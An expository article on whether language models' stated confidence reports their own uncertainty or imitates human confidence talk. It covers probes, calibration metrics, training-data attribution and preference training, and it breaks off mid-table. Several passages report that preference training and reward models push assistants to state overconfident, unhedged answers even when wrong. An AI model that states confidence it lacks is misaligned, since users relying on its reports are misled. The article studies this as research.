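# Whether a language model's stated confidence reports its own uncertainty or imitates how people talk about confidence

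## Stated confidence, internal uncertainty and how the two are compared

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. A user who asks the model a factual question can also ask how sure it is, and the model will write a number such as "90%" or a phrase such as "almost certain". This is the model's stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized or verbal confidence.

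Developers want to use a model's stated confidence to decide which answers to show, which to check and which to hand to a person. Asking for it takes almost no extra computation, and it is available even from commercial models that return only text. But a model writes "90%" the same way it writes everything else, and it learned to write by predicting what people write. The figure may carry information about the model's own uncertainty on the question, or it may be what people tend to write in that context.

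### The signals one question yields

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. The B58 is a bus, and the right answer is Volvo Buses. BMW, however, makes an engine with the same designation, and BMW is what the model usually answers. The researchers scored both answers in several ways:

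| Signal | "BMW" (wrong) | "Volvo Buses" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.761 | about 0 |
| Token probability, adjusted for length | 0.873 | 0.001 |
| P(True) | 0.941 | 0.980 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.024 | 0.465 |

Token probability is the chance that the model writes exactly this string. For an answer *a* made of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, following a question *q*, it is a product:

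P(*a* | *q*) = P(*a*₁ | *q*) × P(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) × … × P(*a*ₙ | *q*, *a*₁ … *a*ₙ₋₁)

A longer answer's probability is the product of more numbers below one, so it comes out lower. Researchers often correct for this by taking the *n*th root, as in the table's second row. Both versions reflect wording as much as fact. Probability is split between "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", for example, although the researchers accept both as correct. A false sentence can also score well if each word follows naturally from the last. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows".

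Sampling agreement avoids the wording problem. It is measured by running the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counting how many answers mean the same thing. "BMW" has a token probability of 0.76, so ten runs would return it seven or eight times on average, for an agreement of about 0.75. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group two answers together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. They then compute the entropy (a measure of spread) over the groups, using ten answers per question. This detects arbitrary errors, as when a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may name one variant of a protein on one run and a different variant on the next. It does not detect an error that the model repeats every time. In a small test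 by Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, three further samples all agreed with four of the nine wrong answers from DeepSeek Flash and two of the eight from Claude Sonnet 5.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from a network's internal activations. Most language models are transformers, which pass every token of the text through a stack of layers (28 in a typical model with seven billion parameters). After each layer, each token has its own list of a few thousand numbers, called its activation (or hidden state) at that layer. Tokens can draw on the activations of earlier tokens but not later ones. The probe usually computes a weighted sum of these numbers and maps it to the range from 0 to 1. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on right and wrong answers to other questions.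 When they applied it to the bus question, it scored "Volvo Buses" above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

P(True) is a form of self-evaluation. The researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability the model assigns to the token "True". This probability is high for both answers to the bus question.

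A model's stated confidence can be obtained by asking for it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a typical request, in which the model must choose among ten phrases, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Gekhman and colleagues tried written scores on several scales but left them out of their comparison because the scores performed poorly, so there is no published figure for stated confidence on the bus question. If the model wrote 95% for BMW, its stated confidence, token probability and P(True) would all be high, while a classifier on the model's activations gives BMW a 2% chance of being right.

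The signals also differ in the model access and computation they require, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) sorts them by both. Stated confidence and sampling agreement need only text, though sampling multiplies the computation by the number of answers. Token probability needs the model's output probabilities, and a probe needs its hidden states.

### Why "internal uncertainty" is not one quantity

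The evidence suggests that these signals are not all noisy readings of a single inner quantity, the model's "real" uncertainty, against which one could check the stated number. Each signal also has problems of its own.

Token probability depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the surrounding prompt. The answers had an average length-adjusted probability of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The answers' ranking by probability also changed, so no simple rescaling would reconcile the two sets of scores. When a model reasons before answering, the written reasoning is also part of the preceding text. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives a formula for this case in which each answer token's probability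 is conditional on the reasoning. An answer that follows "so it must be BMW" will look certain whatever came before.

Stated confidence is no steadier and can change with the format or wording of the request. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models, none above seven billion parameters, for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing. The highest rank correlation between any two formats was 0.25. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero, so answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeded two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. Larger models may well be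 more consistent. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the confidence request but kept the answers fixed, the stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers.

Probes have a different weakness, which is that each one measures whatever property it was trained to detect. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result in chains of arithmetic and trained probes to detect it. The probes did this almost perfectly but were nearly useless for predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. A network can therefore encode that a step is wrong without encoding that its final answer will be wrong.

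The signals can also diverge during a conversation. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked four of them through conversations in which a user re-asked the question, agreed or objected. In Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell over the turns, even where accuracy stayed flat or rose, while token probability often rose on the same turns. P(True) hardly moved unless the user pushed a wrong answer. A probe fitted to first-turn answers and then frozen gave higher readings both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. In that model, the probe therefore tracked commitment to an answer more than truth, though on four of the other five models the pattern did not hold up on new questions. A claim that stated confidence does or does not match internal uncertainty therefore means little unless it specifies the measurement used.

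### Calibration and discrimination

Most studies avoid the problem by comparing confidence with whether the answer was right, which researchers can grade. They use two scores that measure different things.

Calibration is the match between confidence and the rate of correct answers: of the answers a model gives at 70%, 70% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

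ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

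Two hypothetical models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A states 90% every time, so all its answers fall into one bin with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.70, and its ECE is 0.20. All 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. Model B states 80% on its seven right answers and 60% on its three wrong ones. Accuracy is 1.0 in the 80% bin, a gap of 0.20, and 0 in the 60% bin, a gap of 0.60. Its ECE is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.32. The right answer has the higher confidence in all 21 pairs, so its AUROC is 1.0.

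Model A is thus better calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. With model B, checking every answer given with less than 70% confidence catches every error. Model B's miscalibration is also easier to correct. A user with some graded answers could learn to read its 80% as "right" and its 60% as "wrong". For model A, the user could at best learn to read 90% as 70%, which brings its ECE to zero but leaves its AUROC at 0.5. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Lower is better, and the score is 0.25 for A and about 0.14 for B.

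Real models fall between these extremes. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B. In practice, stated confidence can also achieve a low calibration error by staying near the average success rate. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence had half the calibration error of sampling agreement (0.033 against 0.068, with ten bins) but also half its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. After recalibration, the stated figures clustered near the overall success rate, and in nine of ten combinations of model and question set they never went above 0.50. Sampling agreement had the better Brier score.

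Meyer and colleagues got the opposite ranking from newer and stronger models. Stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5, against 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement. The exact figures deserve little weight because the test had 99 questions, each model made only eight or nine errors, and Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers where Ghosh and colleagues drew ten. Still, findings about stated confidence in small open models may not hold for current commercial ones and need to be checked.

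Both scores measure how stated confidence relates to correctness, but many processes can produce the same relation, so even a perfect score doesn't show where the confidence came from. Suppose the seven questions that model B got right were about capital cities and the three it got wrong were about minor novelists. The rule "80% for capitals, 60% for novelists" would give the same perfect AUROC, and someone who had never used model B could have written it. Perfect calibration is even easier to achieve, because a model that has learned that similar systems get about 70% on such quizzes can state 70% for every answer.

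### Four places the number could come from

Suppose again that Gemma writes "95%" after "BMW". The simplest explanation is imitation: people who answer a trivia question and add a figure tend to give a high, round one, and the model continues the pattern. Xiong and colleagues found that models of 2023 mostly stated values between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and suggested that this habit came from people. Probability words show a similar likeness. Petridis and Pelechrinis (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, report that 19 models reproduce the structure of human usage, biases included, though they drift upwards on words like "improbable". Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, went to the training data itself. They estimated whether a model's stated confidence owed more to documents about the question's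 subject or to documents that merely talk about confidence. The second kind won more often for OLMo2-13B and the first kind for its smaller sibling OLMo2-7B, so the pull of generic confidence talk seems to vary from model to model. (The influence estimates are noisy for single examples, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge.)

The number could also be an inference from public cues, which are features of the question or answer that any reader could use, such as topic, obscurity or length. Such cues can be quite informative. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the model had answered, whether its ten sampled answers would disagree. For factual questions, they compared each probe, at the first layer where it became informative, with a classifier that used only the frequencies of words in the question. The probe failed to beat the classifier in nine of eleven cases. Probes at deeper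 layers did beat it, although choosing the best of 21 layers inflates their results. To separate public cues from imitation, one could use questions that people answer with assurance but language models often get wrong. Imitation should produce high stated confidence on these questions, while a judgment that takes account of how models perform should produce a lower number.

A third possibility is that the model draws on its own written reasoning when it states its confidence. If it writes "B58 is a BMW engine, though the question says Volvo", that hesitation is evidence about the answer, and the model can use it as any reader could. Researchers can test this by replacing the reasoning with a more assured version while keeping the question and final answer fixed. A change in stated confidence would then show that the text contributed to it.

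Finally, a model's activations may carry information about whether its answer is right that never appears in the text. The reading from Gekhman and colleagues' probe on the bus question is a candidate. To distinguish the use of such information from inference over the written text, one could give the entire transcript to an equally capable second model and ask it, too, to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. If the first model's estimate predicts its own correctness better than the second model's does, the first model is using something beyond the transcript. This advantage is central to what researchers call privileged access, though they disagree on how to define the term.

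A model's stated confidence can reflect both its own uncertainty and imitation of people. For example, a model might write only "90%" or "95%" because it learned that habit from people, but choose between the two based on an internal signal of its uncertainty. A chart of its stated values would look like pure imitation, yet its AUROC could still be high. For most models, the sensible question is how much each source contributes.

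Examining a model's activations gives only limited help in telling whether it reports its own uncertainty or imitates people. A probe can show that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test for use by steering. They find a direction in the activations that distinguishes, for example, high-confidence cases from low-confidence ones, add it while the model is running, and observe the output. Kumaran and colleagues did this to Gemma 3 27B just after its answer, and its stated confidence rose or fell accordingly. This is good evidence that internal states cause the stated confidence. But a model that imitates people or judges a question by its topic would also compute its confidence internally, so the result doesn't rule out either possibility. They also found that these activations account for variation in stated confidence that token probabilities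 do not, which they take as a sign of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But a second model reading the same question and answer might evaluate the fit just as well, so this evaluation may not reflect the first model's own uncertainty.

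## Whose uncertainty next-token prediction teaches a model to express

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training. The network predicts each next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people, and the training software adjusts the network to make the actual next token more probable. These adjustments reduce the cross-entropy loss, which at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual token. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

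Take a forum reply of the form "I am N% sure the answer is X". Let *q*(N) be the share of writers who put N in that context, and *p*(N) the probability that the model gives it. The average loss at the position of the number is

−Σ *q*(N) log *p*(N) = H(*q*) + KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

H(*q*), the entropy of the writers' figures, measures how much they vary, and the model cannot change it. KL(*q* ‖ *p*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the writers'. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each N the probability with which writers produce it. The formula does not relate N to the model's own chance of being right.

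Suppose that people find a question easy but the model would answer it correctly only 30% of the time. Of 100 people who reply to it, 80 write that they are 95% confident, 15 write 90% and 5 write 30%. A model that predicts these three confidence levels in the same proportions has an average loss of 0.61 (with natural logarithms). A model that puts 90% of its probability on "30%", 8% on "95%" and 2% on "90%" states its real success rate most of the time, but its loss is 2.61. Training pushes the second model towards the first. The best single prediction is "95%", and it would be the same if the model's success rate were 3% or 99%.

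*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, states the core of the imitation account, which is that models learn how people express confidence but not how often people are right when they express it. The second part seems too strong, because the model also has to predict the answer that follows a confidence figure, and its loss there is lowest when its predictions match the answers writers give after that figure. If people who claim 90% confidence name the right capital in 85 cases out of 100, a model has a reason to learn that success rate too, but it is the writers' rate rather than the model's own.

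The argument is about the optimum of pretraining, which real training only approaches. Later training stages can use other targets, such as whether the answer was correct.

### Questions that are easy for people and hard for models

Questions that are easy for people and hard for models can separate imitation from honest self-report. For each question, researchers would record the confidence people state, the confidence the model states, and the model's success rate over many attempts. They would then check whether people's stated confidence or the model's success rate better predicts the model's stated confidence. People's stated confidence is a better measure here than their error rate, because people are also miscalibrated and the model is trained to predict what they write.

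Human and model difficulty differ enough to make the test possible. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares human-derived difficulty labels for competition mathematics with the share of eight open models that got each problem wrong. The rank correlation was 0.35 on one set of 500 problems and 0.54 on another. Noise explains some of the mismatch, since a share out of eight is a coarse measure. When Bao and colleagues split the models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.52 on the first set and 0.85 on the second. On the second set, at least, the models' difficulty rankings match each other much more closely than they match the human labels. The main analysis relates confidence signals only to the models' error rates, so it leaves open whether stated confidence follows human or model difficulty.

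In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam from 1 to 10 without solving them. The ratings had a correlation of only −0.19 with the models' accuracy. The models recognized the hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their success. This pattern could arise if the ratings followed people's idea of difficulty, or if they followed nothing in particular.

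Models are also not very good at judging what people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked them to estimate how hard test items were for students. The estimates correlated with the real difficulty at 0.44 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for the newer GPT-5, and the models agreed more closely with each other than with the students' results. So a model whose stated confidence doesn't follow human difficulty might still be imitating people, but with a poor idea of what they find easy.

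A resemblance to human error is weaker evidence of imitation than it seems. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found average confidence of 88% against accuracy of 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on easy ones, a pattern long known in people as the hard-easy effect. One test gave the models a person's sex and minimum age, and asked them to guess the age at death and state the chance that the guess would fall within a given margin. On average, they stated a 34% chance for a margin of one year, when the true chance was 10%, and an 81% chance for a margin of 20 years, when the true chance was 92%.

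As Michael and colleagues explain, any confidence signal that responds to difficulty less strongly than accuracy does will produce this pattern. A model with a noisy reading of its own uncertainty would show it too. A person's age at death is also about as unpredictable for people as for models, so the test cannot show whether the stated figure follows the model's difficulty or people's. One of its results does suggest that the stated figures reflect more than human habit. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance averaged 0.94 for the five models sold as reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Since human writers would have given the same figures whichever model was answering, the difference probably comes from later training or from the reasoning the models wrote out.

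### How much accuracy imitation can produce

Imitated confidence can still be useful, because people's confidence also falls as questions get harder, and what is hard for people is often hard for models. Suppose a model answers 50 questions that people find easy and 50 that they find hard. It copies the writers' confidence figures, 95% for the easy questions and 60% for the hard ones, and gets 40 of the easy questions and 20 of the hard ones right. Pairing each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones gives 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,200 pairs, and another 1,000 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore 1,700 ÷ 2,400, or 0.71, which happens to match Gemma 3 27B's, even though the model has used no information about itself.

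### Inferring the author's competence

A more serious objection is that the loss argument gives the best prediction for a given context, and the context includes evidence about who is writing. A reply that uses precise terminology and gets the details right probably comes from someone who knows the subject, and such people may state different confidence figures from beginners. A model that uses these cues achieves a lower loss than one that averages over all writers. When a user asks a model how sure it is, the model itself wrote the preceding answer. A model that is good at judging authors might therefore take its own authorship into account, and state a lower figure on questions that language models tend to get wrong, even if people find them easy.

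For this to work in the example above, the training text would have to include authors who are right about 30% of the time on such questions and who admit it. People with that success rate often don't know they have it. Text written by earlier language models would help only if those models had stated their confidence honestly.

The model's own uncertainty could also affect N more directly, although the loss doesn't require it. If writers are more confident when they are right, then judging whether X is right helps the model predict N, and it can make that judgment only from its own knowledge. Where it lacks that knowledge, its prediction of the writer's confidence would tend to fall back on an average. In doing this, the model would treat its own answer exactly as it treats a stranger's.

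The evidence on author inference is mixed. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B to take the role of an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. In each role, the models answered sets of ten science questions and, in a separate prompt, estimated how many they could get right. The estimates were higher for the expert and lower for the layman, while accuracy hardly changed. Stated confidence therefore depended on the author described in the prompt, whereas a model assessing its own ability would have given similar estimates in both roles. However, an instruction to play a layman can be read as a request for a layman's confidence, so the experiment doesn't settle how models state confidence when nobody assigns them a role.

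### Calibrated answers are not calibrated confidence statements

Pretraining does produce one form of good calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and measured confidence as the share in the largest group with the same meaning. For base models, which have had no post-training, this share closely matched accuracy in nearly every case where the model answered in a phrase or a sentence. That held for trivia and mathematics, and model size made little difference.

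The explanation starts from the same loss. If a model gives its preferred answer to two-choice questions a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time, its average loss is 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% on all such questions would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy for the network to learn.

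The adjustment is easy only if the network can estimate, before it writes the first word, how its own answers will be distributed. Researchers tested this by training small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict that distribution on school mathematics problems. Calibration was better where the prediction was easier to learn. As the researchers expected from the theory, calibration broke down when base models reasoned at length about mathematics. It also often broke down after post-training.

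A base model's answer probabilities can be calibrated without its confidence statements being calibrated as well. The model learns its answers from those in the training text, which are usually right if the text is mostly accurate, but it learns its confidence figures from whatever figures people wrote. The proof applies to these figures too, because it works for any way of sorting a model's outputs into classes. If we sort them by the stated figure, a calibrated model gives "95%" a probability of 0.8 when 80% of writers in that context put 95%, so it is calibrated about what people write. A model could therefore give the right answer in 30 of 100 samples, scatter the rest over wrong answers and write "95%" after all 100, and no simple adjustment would lower its loss on either the answer or the figure.

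A base model that can predict the spread of its own answers has information about its uncertainty before it starts to write. Pretraining doesn't reward the model for basing its stated confidence on that information, but training on correctness could.

### What people do with words of confidence

Given the loss argument, it matters why people express confidence in ordinary text, and often it isn't to report a probability. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the linguistic research on this. Speakers hedge to be polite, especially towards someone of higher status, and to limit the damage if they are wrong. They strengthen claims to persuade. Studies of the word "possible" found that people use and understand it to mean anything from 17% to 89%. A perfect imitator would reproduce all of this, so its "I'm sure" might reflect a social situation more than anyone's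 uncertainty, including the writer's.

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, looked for these habits in the Pile, a widely used collection of pretraining text. They counted phrases in its section from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites:

| Phrases | Per million words in questions | Per million words in answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
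| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

So the people asking for help used the language of certainty far more than the people providing it. A closer reading of 100 examples suggests why. In questions, "I'm sure" often came from people admitting ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In answers, "I think" was often a polite way to introduce a correction. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%", 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed full confidence.

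Zhou and colleagues also tested whether models had learned the pattern. They added a phrase such as "I'm certain it's" to the end of a trivia question and had the model answer. Across four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after phrases of uncertainty and 40% after phrases of certainty. After "I'm 90% sure it's", it answered 57% of the questions in one set correctly. GPT-4 showed the same effect on that set, but the gap was only about three percentage points.

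This is what we would expect if the model continues each phrase the way people who use that phrase typically do. But the evidence is indirect. The counts come from sites where much of the discussion is technical, while the test used trivia, and nobody traced the model's behavior back to those posts. The experiment also reverses the order of a confidence report, because the model is given the phrase first and then supplies the answer.

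### Tracing a stated figure to training documents

Xia and colleagues tried to trace stated confidence to its sources in training data, using a method called TracVC. They applied it mainly to the OLMo models, whose training data are public, with 4,817 questions from five collections. The model first answers a question, and a second prompt then asks for the probability, between 0 and 1, that the answer is correct.

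Next, a search engine finds ten training documents that resemble each question and its answer (the content documents) and ten that resemble the confidence request and the stated figure (the confidence documents). It ranks them with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It searches the pretraining and post-training data separately.

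They then estimated how much each document influenced the stated confidence. For any text, one can compute a gradient, a long list of numbers that gives the direction in which to change the network so as to make that text more probable. If the gradient for a training document points the same way as the gradient for the model's own exchange, then learning from the document also made the exchange more likely. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

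influence of document *d* = cos(∇loss(*d*), ∇loss(question, answer, request, figure))

It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. To save computation, the method takes gradients only with respect to the vectors that represent the input tokens.

Finally, each of the ten content documents is up against each of the ten confidence documents, which makes 100 comparisons per question. The content-over-confidence ratio is the number of comparisons that content documents win, divided by the number they lose. A ratio above 1 means that content documents had the higher score more often. The last column below converts the combined ratio into a share of comparisons:

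| Model | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Combined | Won by content documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2-13B may mimic the language of certainty without basing it on the subject matter. The differences are modest as a share of comparisons. The suggestion that larger models imitate more is also based on a single model with 13 billion parameters.

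The method has several limits. BM25 matches words, so it can miss a relevant document that is worded differently and return an irrelevant one that contains "confidence". Ten documents of each kind are a tiny part of the training data. For the pretraining data of all the OLMo models, the researchers used one existing index, of a corpus called Dolma v1.7, so those results depend on how well it matches the data each model was trained on. Influence scores for single documents can also be poor predictors of the effect of retraining the model without them, which is why the ratio pools many comparisons.

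The result depends on the pooling method. For OLMo2-13B, the content documents lost most of the comparisons but had the higher average influence, which can happen when they lose many comparisons narrowly and win others by a wide margin. The model therefore leans towards generic confidence talk by the ratio but towards the subject by the average.

When the researchers removed the stated figure from the exchange and recomputed the scores, the combined ratio hardly changed, going from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. They report this as a sign of robustness, but it also means the ratio probably explains little about why the model wrote 0.95 and not 0.6. The ratio may mostly reflect which documents resemble the question, the answer and the request.

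The ratio also doesn't clearly separate imitation from self-report. Even a model that reported its own uncertainty perfectly would have had to learn what a probability between 0 and 1 looks like, most obviously from documents about confidence. And a strong influence from documents about Alcatraz, the subject of one of the test questions, could mean that the model knows the topic, or only that it has learned to sound sure about famous prisons.

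Xia and colleagues also tracked the ratio across stages of post-training. It rose for OLMo-7B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B but not for the two OLMo2 models, and it generally stayed on the same side of 1. They take this as a hint that pretraining determines which kind of document dominates. But the earliest versions they tested had already been through one round of post-training, and this comparison used only post-training documents.

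## How post-training changes what models say about their confidence

After pretraining, developers turn the network into an assistant through further stages of training, called post-training. The first is usually instruction tuning, in which the model still predicts the next token, but in example conversations between a user and an assistant. The model learns how sure the writers of these examples sound, just as it did with the writers of its pretraining text. Ulmer and colleagues counted confidence phrases in 10,000 examples from each of four public instruction-tuning collections. In three of the collections, phrases that strengthen a claim outnumbered phrases that weaken it, although many phrases were neutral or ambiguous.

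The next stage is usually preference training, which rewards the model for text that people prefer to read, whether or not a person would have written it.

### From raters' choices to the model's wording

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It reads a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and gives the answer a score *R*(*x*, *y*). For a chosen answer *y*₁ and a rejected answer *y*₂, its loss is

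−log σ(*R*(*x*, *y*₁) − *R*(*x*, *y*₂))

The function σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*) turns the difference in scores, *z*, into a predicted probability that raters choose the first answer. Finally, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the assistant on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

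Training on human ratings can turn raters' slight preference for unhedged answers into a large drop in hedging. Suppose that two answers differ only in a hedge, and raters choose the plain one 55% of the time. The reward model's loss is lowest when it scores the plain answer higher by log(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or 0.20. Developers usually also penalize the assistant for moving away from its starting point, with some weight β. At the best balance of reward and penalty, the odds of a plain answer over a hedged one are multiplied by e^(0.20 ÷ β). With β = 0.1, that is a factor of 7.4, so an assistant that hedged half its answers before training would now hedge 12% of them. Unless the reward model scores confident errors lower, hedging falls for right and wrong answers alike.

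### What raters and reward models favor

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared how often models expressed certainty and uncertainty at different stages of training. Base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 wrote more phrases of uncertainty than of certainty, while the RLHF versions wrote more phrases of certainty. An instruction-tuned GPT-3 model still resembled the base model, which suggests that RLHF caused the change.

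The researchers also examined the preference data behind one open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones. But phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.9% against 2.7%), so the raters disliked hedging but did not prefer phrases like "I'm certain". The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, phrases of certainty 0.82 and phrases of uncertainty −1.86. These scores are for openings such as "I think it's" with no answer attached, which is an unusual input for a reward model but isolates the wording. Plain statements also come across as confident. In an experiment with 25 people, participants relied on them nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on phrases of certainty.

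In a similar test, Leng, Huang and colleagues (*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, 2024) made two copies of each answer and added a random numerical confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. A reward model and a DPO-trained model consistently favored the copy with the high score, even when raters had originally rejected the answer.

They also trained Llama 3 8B with PPO on the same prompts under two reward models, an ordinary one and one adjusted to favor high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. On a set of science questions, the calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence was 0.096 with the ordinary reward model and 0.027 with the adjusted one. On a set of commonsense questions, it was 0.222 and 0.121. Since the two runs differed only in the reward model, this is good evidence that the way the ordinary reward model scores confidence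 contributes to overconfidence. Later methods reward calibration directly.

Leng and colleagues also report that ordinary preference training worsens calibration, but their results are mixed. They tested Llama 3 8B on six sets of questions, with and without written reasoning, and its calibration error (ECE) was lower after PPO in nine of the twelve cases. AUROC rose in six cases and fell in six. Much of the improvement in ECE may come from more accurate answers. On school mathematics with reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26, which is what we would see if the model stated almost 100% confidence both before and after. A more secure finding is that, on the commonsense questions, two preference-trained models kept mostly to the top of a 0-to-10 confidence scale, while their earlier versions used more of it.

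Reward models have improved since then, but the bias against hedging persists. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the one from the 2024 study and one at the top of a public leaderboard. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

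The researchers then found the direction in each reward model's activations that separates hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it. Each model then scored plain wording higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where it had not. The reward models therefore contained information that could have made them reward hedging selectively, but a general preference for plain wording outweighed it. The test covered open reward models, not the assistants trained with them, so it does not show how strong the effect is in commercial systems.

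Fixing one bias may also make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalizing long answers, a common remedy for reward models that overrate length, removes words that express doubt, though it did not test this directly.

### Why stated confidence can beat answer probabilities

Given these biases, one might expect stated confidence to be the worst signal of uncertainty after preference training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that it was often better calibrated than the model's own answer probabilities. They tested five assistants on trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Since many commercial models did not expose token probabilities, the researchers estimated answer probabilities from ten samples. Their comparison is therefore really between stated confidence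 and sampling agreement. In each cell below, the first figure is the ECE of agreement and the second is that of stated confidence, when the model gave one answer and one number:

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
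| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

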